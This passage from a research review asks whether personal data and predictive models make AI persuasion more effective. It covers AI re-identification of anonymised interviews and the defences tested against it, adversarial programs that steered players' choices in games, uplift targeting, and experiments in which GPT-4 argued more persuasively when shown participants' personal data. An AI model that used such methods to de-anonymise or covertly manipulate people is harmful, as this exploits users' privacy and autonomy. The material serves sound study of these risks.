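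A second project, Twin-2K-500, asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the project's digital twins matched people's answers 71.7% of the time. This was about 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies a human rate of about 82% (71.7 / 0.877). The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested.

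Individual data barely improved accuracy when researchers asked digital twins about topics less closely related to that data. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with rich personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins with only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The difference between the two types of twins was not statistically significant. Park and colleagues may have found a larger gain because a life-story interview is close in subject to a survey about life and opinions.

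### What defences achieve

The usual way to anonymise text is to delete names, places, dates and other explicit identifiers. When Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on comments that stated facts openly and had little effect on the hardest ones, where the clues were in the phrasing and context. In the comment about the Angel, the tool might delete the landmark but would probably leave "clamming" and "canny".

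Wen and Li compared several defences against re-identification on their sample of 143 interviews. The table gives the average success rate of 12 AI attackers, some much weaker than others.

| Defence | Interviewees correctly named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and other explicit identifiers | 62.0% |
| Masking and then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Redacting passages that a specially trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
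| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacking model to respect privacy | 21.6% |

After masking, at least one attacker could still name 85% of the interviewees. The privacy instruction worked best on average, but anyone who controls the model can leave it out. The instruction also affected what the models wrote more than what they found. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found the name.

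Rewriting text with AI protects anonymity better than deleting explicit identifiers. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) had a model with web search list the details that might identify an interviewee, then had a model replace them with vaguer ones. They tested this on 53 real interviews that an AI agent had previously traced to a person or a small group. Deleting explicit identifiers left 26 to 40 of them traceable, depending on the attacker, while the best versions of the rewriting method left 0 to 7. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information that researchers would want from them.

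These defences protect text that someone publishes or shares. They do little against a persuasive chatbot, because the company that runs it already has the original conversation.

### What a persuader could use

A name identifies someone, but a persuader can't tell from it what to say to them. Its main use is to find other records about the person, such as a voter file or a purchase history.

Models infer a person's location, age and occupation fairly well, and these facts suggest which topics and examples that person will find relevant. An AI trying to persuade a night-shift worker in Gateshead to support higher spending on buses could mention the local traffic and the journey home after a shift. But many other people share those circumstances, and campaigns often have such facts already.

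An AI with access to a person's chatbot conversations often doesn't need to infer the debts, illnesses and fears that Susser and colleagues warned about, because people tell chatbots about them directly. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit personal health information in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Of the messages in which Zaman and Garimella found personal information, 11.6% concerned the user's mood, personality or state of mind and 5.9% concerned money.

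Knowing someone's political views would help a persuader decide where to start, but users state them in only 1.5% of the same messages, and voting preference was among the hardest facts for Zaman and Garimella's model to infer. Knowing their personality and values might help the persuader choose a style of argument. But at a correlation of 0.40, a persuader who wrote one version for introverts and another for extraverts would send the wrong one to more than a third of people, and even the right version might not change their minds.

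## Does predicting a person give the power to change their mind?

A digital twin predicts how a person would answer a question, but a persuader needs to predict how much a particular message would change that answer. For example, software could forecast a lifelong party member's vote with near certainty without helping the other party's campaign change it.

### Two outcomes, only one observed

The individual treatment effect described in the first section is the difference between what a person does after receiving a message and what the same person would have done without it. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, write these outcomes as Y(1) and Y(0), so the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. If a person sees an advertisement and then votes, Y(1) is 1. Y(0) could be 0, in which case the person voted because of the advertisement,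 or 1, in which case they would have voted anyway.

Data on behaviour alone can't supply the missing outcome. Suppose a phone company has ten years of records on which customers left, but has never offered any of them a discount to stay. The records contain only Y(0), the outcome without an offer. A model might learn to predict departures perfectly from them, but the records would be the same whether a discount would keep every customer, keep none or cause more to leave. Records that include past offers can also mislead. If staff made offers mainly to customers who had complained, those customers probably left more often than the rest, which would make the offer look harmful even if it helped.

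Assigning offers at random would show the average effect on customers of a given kind, but not the effect on any one of them. If 40% of customers renew without the offer and 50% with it, the offer may have persuaded 10% and put off nobody, or persuaded 30% and put off 20%.

### The customers most likely to leave

In an invented example, a broadband company has 3,000 customers in three equal groups and can afford to send 1,000 of them a discount.

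| Customers | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Customers kept per 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a town the company doesn't serve | 80% | 78% | 20 |
| Comparing prices as their contract ends | 40% | 25% | 150 |
| Settled, with no thought of leaving | 5% | 7% | −20 |

A model that predicted departures perfectly would rank the people who are moving as the most likely to leave. If the company sent all its offers to them, it would keep 20 customers. Sending the offers to 1,000 customers at random would keep about 50, and sending them to the people comparing prices would keep 150. The company would therefore keep more customers by ignoring the model's accurate predictions than by sending offers to the people most likely to leave.

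The settled customers leave more often when they get the offer because it reminds them that they can leave. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work* describes research by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher in which real campaigns to keep customers often made them more likely to leave.

*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) compared two ways of choosing customers for a real retention programme. Targeting those most likely to leave worked considerably worse than targeting those on whom the programme had the largest estimated effect. Marketers call the second approach uplift modelling. According to Athey and colleagues, later marketing research has produced similar results.

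Athey and colleagues made the same comparison with reminders to students at the City University of New York. In 2017 the university randomly chose half of 25,167 community college students to receive texts and emails about renewing their applications for financial aid. The reminders increased the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then used the results to estimate what would have happened if the university had sent reminders to only half of the students, chosen in different ways.

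| Students who get the reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated directly | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated from their chance of applying | 75% |

Texting the students who seemed most at risk, though intuitive, worked less well here than texting students chosen at random. Many of the at-risk students had dropped out or were far from applying, and a text message was too weak to change that. If a reminder multiplied everyone's odds of applying by 1.35, a student with a 50% chance would go up to 57%, while a student with a 5% chance would go up to only 6.6%.

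The best policy in the table still used predictions of behaviour, because a student's chance of applying was a good guide to the effect of a reminder. But the university could learn this only from a randomised experiment. Beforehand, it could just as reasonably have guessed that reminders work best on students who are unlikely to apply.

Effects were also much harder to estimate than behaviour. Even with 25,000 students, the real differences between students were only about 60% to 80% as large as the direct estimates. The correlation r in the formula for gains from tailoring is a correlation with effects, so how accurately a model infers someone's age or predicts their survey answers may be a poor guide to r.

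### Steering people's choices in simple games

The best evidence that prediction does give power comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They built programs, which they called adversaries, that steered people's choices in three simple games. The method had three steps:

1. They collected data from people playing a game normally, and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice from the game so far.
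2. They used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this simulated player, because training it against real people would have taken far too many games.
3. They let the adversary play against new people. In two of the games, the neural network tracked each person's choices and the adversary used this information to plan its next move.

| Game | What the adversary controlled | People in training data | New people tested | Result |
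|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, 100 times | When each square paid a reward | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones, 350 times | The order of the shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order |
| Invest money with a partner, 10 rounds | How much the partner paid back | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |

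In the game with squares, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. It rewarded the target square early on. Once a player had settled on that square, it assigned rewards to the other one when the player was unlikely to choose it and so would not notice them. In the investment game, it won people's trust with generous repayments, then cut the repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. Another version used the same method to make the two sides' earnings more equal.

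An accurate model of the players made a large difference. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard computer algorithm that learns from rewards. That adversary got their simulated human player to make the target choice only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data.

These results are consistent with the failures of prediction in marketing because the neural network was trained on people's reactions to the things the adversary would later control. In the investment game, for instance, the training data came from people whose partner repaid random amounts, which made it a randomised experiment on the effect of repayments. The phone company's records contain no comparable data because nobody in them had received an offer.

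The games also made steering people easier than it is in most of life. Players chose between two squares, with no reason to prefer either, and each reward was worth one cent. Everything they knew about the squares came from the adversary, which saw the result of each move within seconds and had 100 chances to influence the same person. By contrast, someone with a long-held opinion on nuclear power has reasons for it and also hears about the subject from friends and the news.

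Even in these conditions, the influence was limited. Players still chose the other square 30% of the time, and the adversary was less effective against people than against the simulated player. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary can push people into situations absent from the training data, where the model's predictions may be poor. A persuasive AI that tried unusual arguments would face the same problem.

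### A competition to engineer choices

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) asked whether models of choice had become accurate enough to engineer behaviour. They announced a competition to test this, using much the same game, again with 100 choices and 25 rewards for each option. Researchers submitted algorithms that decided when to give the rewards, and the organisers tested the algorithms on 3,521 people.

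The winning algorithm relied on people's attraction to regularity rather than on a detailed predictive model (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*). It rewarded the target option in an easily noticed pattern, such as every third choice, and slowly stretched the pattern as the player went along. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until the player returned to the target. Across two nearly identical versions, 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time.

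This is almost the same as the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved with a neural network trained on 484 people, though the two experiments had different participants. Using one correct idea about what influences people in general worked about as well as using a flexible model of how they choose.

The results also give a rough idea of how much reacting to the individual helped. The winning algorithm's two versions beat a fixed schedule, which gave everyone the same sequence of rewards, by 3 to 8 points and 2 to 7 points (95% confidence intervals). The fixed schedule must therefore have reached about 65%. If 50% represents no influence, the fixed schedule achieved about three-quarters of the winner's effect without any information about the player.

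Players earned slightly fewer rewards by following the pattern. With the winning algorithm, they collected about 25 on average, no more than they would have got by choosing at random, while those who divided their choices most evenly collected 28. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues caution that the algorithm may work less well outside the laboratory. They also cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice. After adjustment for researchers' tendency to publish only successful results, the average effect of nudges was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for the winning algorithm.

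### Can language models forecast effects?

Language models can forecast the results of many experiments quite well. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated groups. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants, but they were systematically too large. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The correlations were lower for 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), but human experts did no better on those.

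Newer models have also done well on experiments in economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or 1.3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Always predicting the average result of the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, or about 2 points. On the same questions, Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1.

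A persuader could use such forecasts to find the best general message without testing each one on people. But to tailor a message, the persuader must know how its effect differs between people, and a good forecast of the average effect doesn't show this. Some of Vivalt's questions are about particular subgroups, but the accuracy figures combine these with the rest.

Researchers can observe how a real person responds with a treatment or without it, but not both. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can run the same simulated survey respondent both ways and subtract one answer from the other. The result is the difference between two predictions, and nobody can check it against the real person because one of that person's two answers will always be missing.

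Researchers can check simulations against the average effects in real experiments, and realistic simulations do not always match them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 messages and exercises about climate change. They compared the models with simple regressions fitted to real responses.

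| Average error (percentage points) | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a person's answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Estimating the effect of a message or exercise | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models predicted answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their error in estimating effects was about twice as large. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of answers from similar people, the models predicted answers more accurately, but their estimates of effects got worse in eight cases out of nine. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10.

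Part of the problem was that the models overestimated how much people act on their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 to 0.75 among the simulated ones, depending on the instructions. A persuader who relied on such a simulation would too often expect a change of opinion to change behaviour. The three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were much weaker than those Vivalt tested in 2026, so newer models may make this mistake less often.

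Training on experiments could help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for experiments it had not seen matched the distribution of people's responses 26% better than before this training. Given Li and Ji's results, its estimates of effects may not have improved as much.

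None of these results shows that a language model can identify the people a message will influence. Athey and colleagues checked their statistical estimates against the randomised experiment. Reminders helped the half of students with the higher estimates by about three to five percentage points more than the other half. Researchers could test a language model in the same way, giving it each person's history.

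### What a persuader needs besides prediction

A persuader needs causal knowledge of what would happen if it said one thing rather than another. The most reliable way to get this knowledge is to experiment. A company whose chatbot has millions of users could vary the replies at random and compare the results. The persuasion reward model was a small step in this direction, since it was trained on how far opinions moved in real conversations. Learning which replies work on which people would take far more data, since the estimates were noisy even with 25,000 students and a single set of reminders.

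The persuader must also be able to supply whatever would change the person's mind. The broadband customers who are moving might stay if the company extended its network to their new town, but a message can't extend the network. Similarly, an AI could correctly predict that an opponent of nuclear power would come to support it if his daughter took a job at a nuclear power station, but have no way to make that happen.

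Feedback is harder to get in persuasion than in the games. The adversary saw every choice of square, which was what it was trying to influence. A chatbot trying to change someone's vote sees only what the person types. The person may agree out of politeness or to end the conversation, and because the ballot is secret, the chatbot can't see how they voted.

Repeated access helps most when the person faces the same choice many times. In the game with squares, a program can repeatedly record how one player reacts after a reward and after no reward, which comes close to observing both outcomes for the same individual. Opinions do not reset in this way, so once a conversation has persuaded someone to support nuclear power, nobody can find out how a different argument would have affected that person beforehand. An AI assistant in daily use could still try another approach when one fails and apply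 what it learned on one subject to the next.

Even perfect prediction might bring no influence. If no message would persuade someone, a perfect model would predict that every message would fail. The persuader could use that forecast only to direct the effort at someone else.

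## What did targeting by personality and politics achieve before chatbots?

Before chatbots, few advertisers or campaigns could afford to write a separate message for each person, so they targeted people with ready-made ones. Much of this targeting is based on the matching hypothesis, the idea that a message works better when it fits the recipient's personality, values or sense of identity. A campaign for better bus services might stress fairness to one voter and value for money to another.

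Most of the early support for targeting by personality came from small laboratory experiments. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) cites two typical ones. In the first, people were more likely to change their initial opinion when a computer gave them advice in a style that matched how dominant they were. In the second, people liked a mobile phone more, and were more inclined to buy it, when the advertisement suited their personality. Such experiments relied on questionnaires, and people may behave differently outside the laboratory.

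Health researchers ran larger tests and measured behaviour. They might ask smokers about their habits and reasons for wanting to stop, then print each one a leaflet based on the answers. *Does Tailoring Matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of such printed material, with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between receiving tailored material and changing behaviour was 0.074, equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations. The effect depended partly on what the comparison group received, so some of it may not be a gain over a good general leaflet. The smokers had also told the researchers directly about the behaviour in question, which a political campaign can rarely expect of voters.

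### Advertisements for introverts and extraverts

Matz and colleagues tested the matching hypothesis outside the laboratory in three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database of millions of users' Likes and personality scores to find the Likes most typical of each trait. For example, people who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" tended to be introverts, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts.

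The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. It showed advertisements written for introverts and advertisements written for extraverts to both groups. The second campaign did the same for a crossword app, using openness to experience instead of extraversion. The table gives purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

| Product and audience | Matching advertisements | Mismatched advertisements |
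|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty products, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Across both audiences, women who saw a matching beauty advertisement were 54% more likely to buy. Purchases rose from 9.8 to 15.1 per 100,000 women, or one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women reached. The share of women who clicked was 0.33% whether or not the advertisement matched. For the crossword app, matching raised clicks by more than a third and installations by about 30%, or one extra installation for every 650 people.

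The relative gain matters to the retailer because each purchase cost it about £8 in advertising when the advertisements matched and £10 to £16 when they did not. The absolute gain is a better measure of how much power the method gives over an individual, and it was tiny. Some of the 390 buyers might also have bought without seeing any advertisement, and the campaign had no control group that saw none, so there is no way to estimate how many.

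The comparison with the best single message matters more than the comparison with mismatched messages, which no sensible advertiser would choose on purpose. The crossword advertisements written for people low in openness did better than the others with both audiences, so sending them to everybody would have worked at least as well as matching. For the beauty retailer, sending everyone the introverts' advertisements would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000. Matching improved on that by about 11%, compared with 54% over mismatched advertisements. Even the 11% gain depends on the difference among extraverts between 14.4 purchases per 100,000 with matched advertisements and 11.4 with the introverts' advertisements, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

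The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverts. An advertisement that began "Phew! Hard day?" got 0.37% of them to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual advertisement, which began "Ready? FIRE!" Matz and colleagues did not show the two advertisements to a matching group of extraverts, so the main comparison can't rule out that the new wording was better for everybody. They report further analysis suggesting that it was not.

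### Who saw which advertisement?

In 2018 Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook's ad-delivery software could have produced these differences. The original researchers chose the audiences but did not randomly assign women to advertisements. Facebook decided which women in each audience saw which advertisement.

Meta's system holds an auction each time a user could see an advertisement, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). The winner depends on the advertiser's bid and the system's estimate of how likely the user is to respond as the advertiser wants. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people.

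Suppose two advertisements are equally persuasive, and keen shoppers buy three times as often as other people. If keen shoppers make up 70% of the first advertisement's viewers but only 30% of the second's, the first will sell 50% more per viewer. That is nearly as large as the 54% difference in the beauty campaign.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery software can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought it very unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The beauty campaign gives this view some support. Each set of advertisements did better with the audience it was written for, whereas an advertisement that always reached keener shoppers would have done better with both audiences. The delivery software would have had to find keener shoppers for each set specifically in its matching audience to produce that pattern without any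 real effect of matching. It could have done so, because its predictions depend on the advertisement and the user together.

The problem is common on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, examined 181,890 tests from 2025 in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. In 22% of their comparisons of user characteristics, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In tests that compared a campaign with no campaign, where the same software selects both groups, the figure was 0.16%. The imbalance disappeared when advertisers gave every version identical settings, but the researchers found only 20 such tests. Imbalance can arise when the system chooses where to place an advertisement, and the crossword campaign ran on Facebook, Instagram and a network of other apps.

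Meta does not regard this as a fault, since advertisers usually want to know how a campaign will perform with the software's help. Braun and Schwartz (2024) add that platforms have little incentive to let researchers separate a message's effect from the selection of its audience. The Facebook campaigns therefore suggest that matching helps, but their percentages do not reliably estimate how much.

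### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, made targeting by personality famous. The company advertised that it could do this and that it held more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. Some of its data came from a Facebook personality quiz that also collected information about quiz-takers' friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

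Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ended its investigation in October 2020. It thought the claim about 5,000 pieces of data may have been exaggerated, and found that the company mostly used well-known methods. The company's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data, and some of its own staff doubted them. The regulator investigated the use of personal data and did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote.

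Kosinski, who never worked for the company, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the Facebook campaigns showed that psychological targeting is effective for mass persuasion. But those campaigns sold cosmetics and games. Later research on political advertisements found that matching them to personality gave a small advantage. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that a typical improvement in the match would lead 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 to rate an advertisement as persuasive, though such ratings do not show that anyone's opinion changed.

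Matching apparently works even when people are warned about it. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings about microtargeting, and political advertisements matched to personality kept a persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). People may still react differently to a friend or assistant who exploits something they said in confidence.

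### The best advertisement for each voter

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues avoided the delivery problem by assigning advertisements themselves, in surveys they ran in 2022. They published the results in 2023 as *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. Their first experiment, which MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes, copied what a well-organised campaign might do:

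1. They randomly assigned more than 23,000 people to read basic information about a policy or to watch one of many video advertisements for it. One policy was the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and the other was a universal basic income.
2. They trained a machine learning model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on each type of person.
3. They randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to the basic information, the advertisement that had done best overall, an advertisement picked at random, or the one that the model picked for them.
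4. They also varied how much the model knew, from one to four personal characteristics, such as party, ideology, age and moral values.

The model's choices were about 70% more persuasive than the best single advertisement. This is better evidence than the Facebook campaigns, because random assignment made the groups comparable and the model's choices were tested against a strong general message. The result also supports the first premise of the argument for personal data, that people differ in what persuades them.

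However, the advantage came mainly from one of the two policies. Targeting by four personal characteristics worked no better than targeting by one, such as a voter's party. A relative gain of 70% can also be small in absolute terms, because political advertisements usually have small effects. For example, it would raise an effect of 2 points to 3.4. David Rand, one of the researchers, said that targeting often looks like a good idea but is "clearly not mind control".

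In a second experiment, the model chose which issue to raise with each person, for example healthcare with one voter and taxes with another. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the researchers' finding that this was no more effective than showing everyone a single pretested advertisement on the same issue. It was clearly more effective than showing people untested, untargeted advertisements.

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) found a similarly limited benefit during the 2020 presidential election. A model chose among five advertisements attacking Joe Biden, and its choices worked better than random ones only among voters who did not lean towards either party. Even this gain may have come from avoiding the weak advertisements, which the random selection included.

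### Why more data added so little

Much of a campaign's gain from testing comes from finding a message that works on nearly everybody. Luke Hewitt, one of Tappin's co-authors, argues in his thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?*, that existing theory doesn't reliably predict which messages will persuade, but randomised experiments can show which are strong and which are weak. Campaign staff may also judge messages poorly. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, thinks they find it hard to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement and judge how it will affect people unlike them. A campaign that hasn't tested its messages can therefore gain a lot from doing so before it learns anything about individual voters.

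General messages may work well even on complicated subjects. An LSE Impact Blog post (2025) about a March 2025 British survey of climate messages concluded that campaigns can shift attitudes with broad appeals, without emphasising different things to different people.

Once a campaign has found its best general message, tailoring to one personal characteristic may achieve most of the remaining gain from targeting, because personal characteristics overlap. For example, knowing that an American is a Republican already tells a campaign a good deal about that person's likely ideology and values. In the second section's formula, the gain from tailoring is proportional to r, the correlation between predicted and true differences in a message's effect. Suppose that party alone gives an r of 0.30, ideology alone also gives 0.30, and the correlation between party and ideology is 0.8. Using both raises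 r only to √((0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.09 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.32. If party and ideology were uncorrelated, r would rise to 0.42.

Extra characteristics also divide the data more finely. Suppose about 550 people watch each advertisement. Dividing them into Democrats, Republicans and independents leaves about 180 in each group. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, each group's average has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Adding three levels each of ideology, age and moral values makes 81 types of person, with about seven viewers each and a standard error of nearly 10 points. Machine learning reduces this problem by using data from similar people, but it can't remove it. Tappin and colleagues' result may therefore mean that the extra characteristics don't matter, or that 23,000 people were too few to show how they matter. A real campaign would find it even harder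 to get enough data because, as Rand pointed out, it rarely gets reliable information about attitudes and votes, while a company that sells goods through Facebook learns who bought them.

### A few fixed messages

In all these campaigns and political experiments, people or software chose among a few finished advertisements. If none of them suited a particular voter, knowing more about that voter could not help. Under the formula's assumptions, choosing among five messages yields only about a third of the gain from choosing among 1,000, if r and the differences between people stay the same. The advertisements also provided no way to ask voters questions, answer their objections or try again.

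The personal data was also crude. Matz and colleagues selected people by a single Like, and called their results a conservative estimate for that reason. If only 65% of each audience had the trait, the wrong people would have cancelled out 70% of the difference that matching makes, and perfect knowledge of the trait would have more than tripled the measured difference. More detailed knowledge of individuals could therefore make targeting more effective, as the forecast assumes, but only if matching caused the measured difference in the first place.

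A language model can write a new message for each person from a much fuller description of them. But in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its best general one. The older experiments also can't show whether personal data helps more capable persuaders more than less capable ones, because none of them varied the skill of the advertisement writers.

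## Does personal data make a language model more persuasive?

Trials of messages that language models tailor to individuals seem to contradict one another, largely because researchers have compared those messages with different things. Some compared them with messages written for the opposite sort of person, some with human persuaders, and some with the same model's untailored messages. Only the comparison with untailored messages shows how much personal data adds to persuasiveness.

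### Matched and mismatched messages

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, asked GPT-3 to write pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for "someone who is reserved and quiet". People said which seemed more effective, then took a personality test. Among 471 people, each additional standard deviation of extraversion went with a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the extraverts' advertisement. The figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness, with no effect for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no significant difference.

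A model can therefore write for a type of person from a one-line instruction, and people prefer the version that fits them. But no pair included a general advertisement, so the experiment can't show that tailored advertisements work better than a good general one. Later studies in the series measured effectiveness in other ways and also found personalised messages more effective. The four studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which matched political advertisements to readers' openness, relied on ratings of persuasiveness, like this experiment.

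In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, by Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), participants read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were wrongly tailored, to suit the opposite type of person. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than general ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, about a quarter of a cent more than general posts, which received 11.1%. Wrongly tailored posts received 11.0%.

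Tailoring by AI may not have caused even this gain. The second study reused the AI's posts from the first, so the main change was in the human posts. In the first study, people with training in behavioural science wrote for types assigned to them. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for "someone like you" and competed for a $10 prize. Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped, so the gain could have come from either. Readers in the second study rated the persuasiveness of the AI's tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7, its general posts at 4.94 and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55.

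### GPT-4 in debates

The best-known evidence that personal data makes a language model more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's sex, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

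The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant came to agree more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

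The 81.2% figure is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. In comparisons between a debate against GPT-4 and one against a human, leaving out ties, odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812). More importantly, because the comparison is with human debaters, the figure combines the effect of personal data with any advantage GPT-4 had without it.

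Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the data than without. By the same calculation as before, GPT-4 with data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04), and each group had about 150 debates. Small experiments that barely reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, because a lower estimate would not have been significant.

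This pattern fits Geoffrey Hinton's remark that AI manipulates better than a person if both can see the target's Facebook page, although these debaters saw six survey answers instead. The human debaters may have done badly with the data because they had to read it and work out how to use it in limited time.

The experiment's limit on reply length may have made personal data unusually useful. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages of a debate. With room for so few claims, knowing which ones would suit the listener may have mattered more. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used the data to choose which issues to raise, since the tone, vocabulary and length of its replies were much the same with and without the data. That is consistent with the length limit having an effect, but nobody has repeated the debates with longer replies.

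Participants also had to argue for a side themselves. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, their opinions tended to move towards the side they were defending. Much of the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data may therefore have been to stop people from talking themselves into a position, which is different from persuading someone who is only listening. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, personalised GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was no longer statistically significant.

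Comparisons with humans can also leave it unclear whether an AI's advantage comes from personal data. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that participants preferred an AI's personality-tailored advertisements to a human expert's 51.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. In a separate study, the advertisements weren't tailored but used general principles such as authority and scarcity, and participants clearly preferred the AI's versions, choosing them 59.1% of the time. The two studies differed in other ways, so they don't show that tailoring made the AI worse.

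### Tailored and general messages from the same model

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* compared general messages with personalized ones in a study of 8,587 participants. GPT-4 wrote each participant a 200-word message on one of four American policy issues. Some messages were general, some used between one and nine facts about the reader, and others used incorrect facts. The table gives the persuasive effect of each type in percentage points.

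| Issue | General message | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
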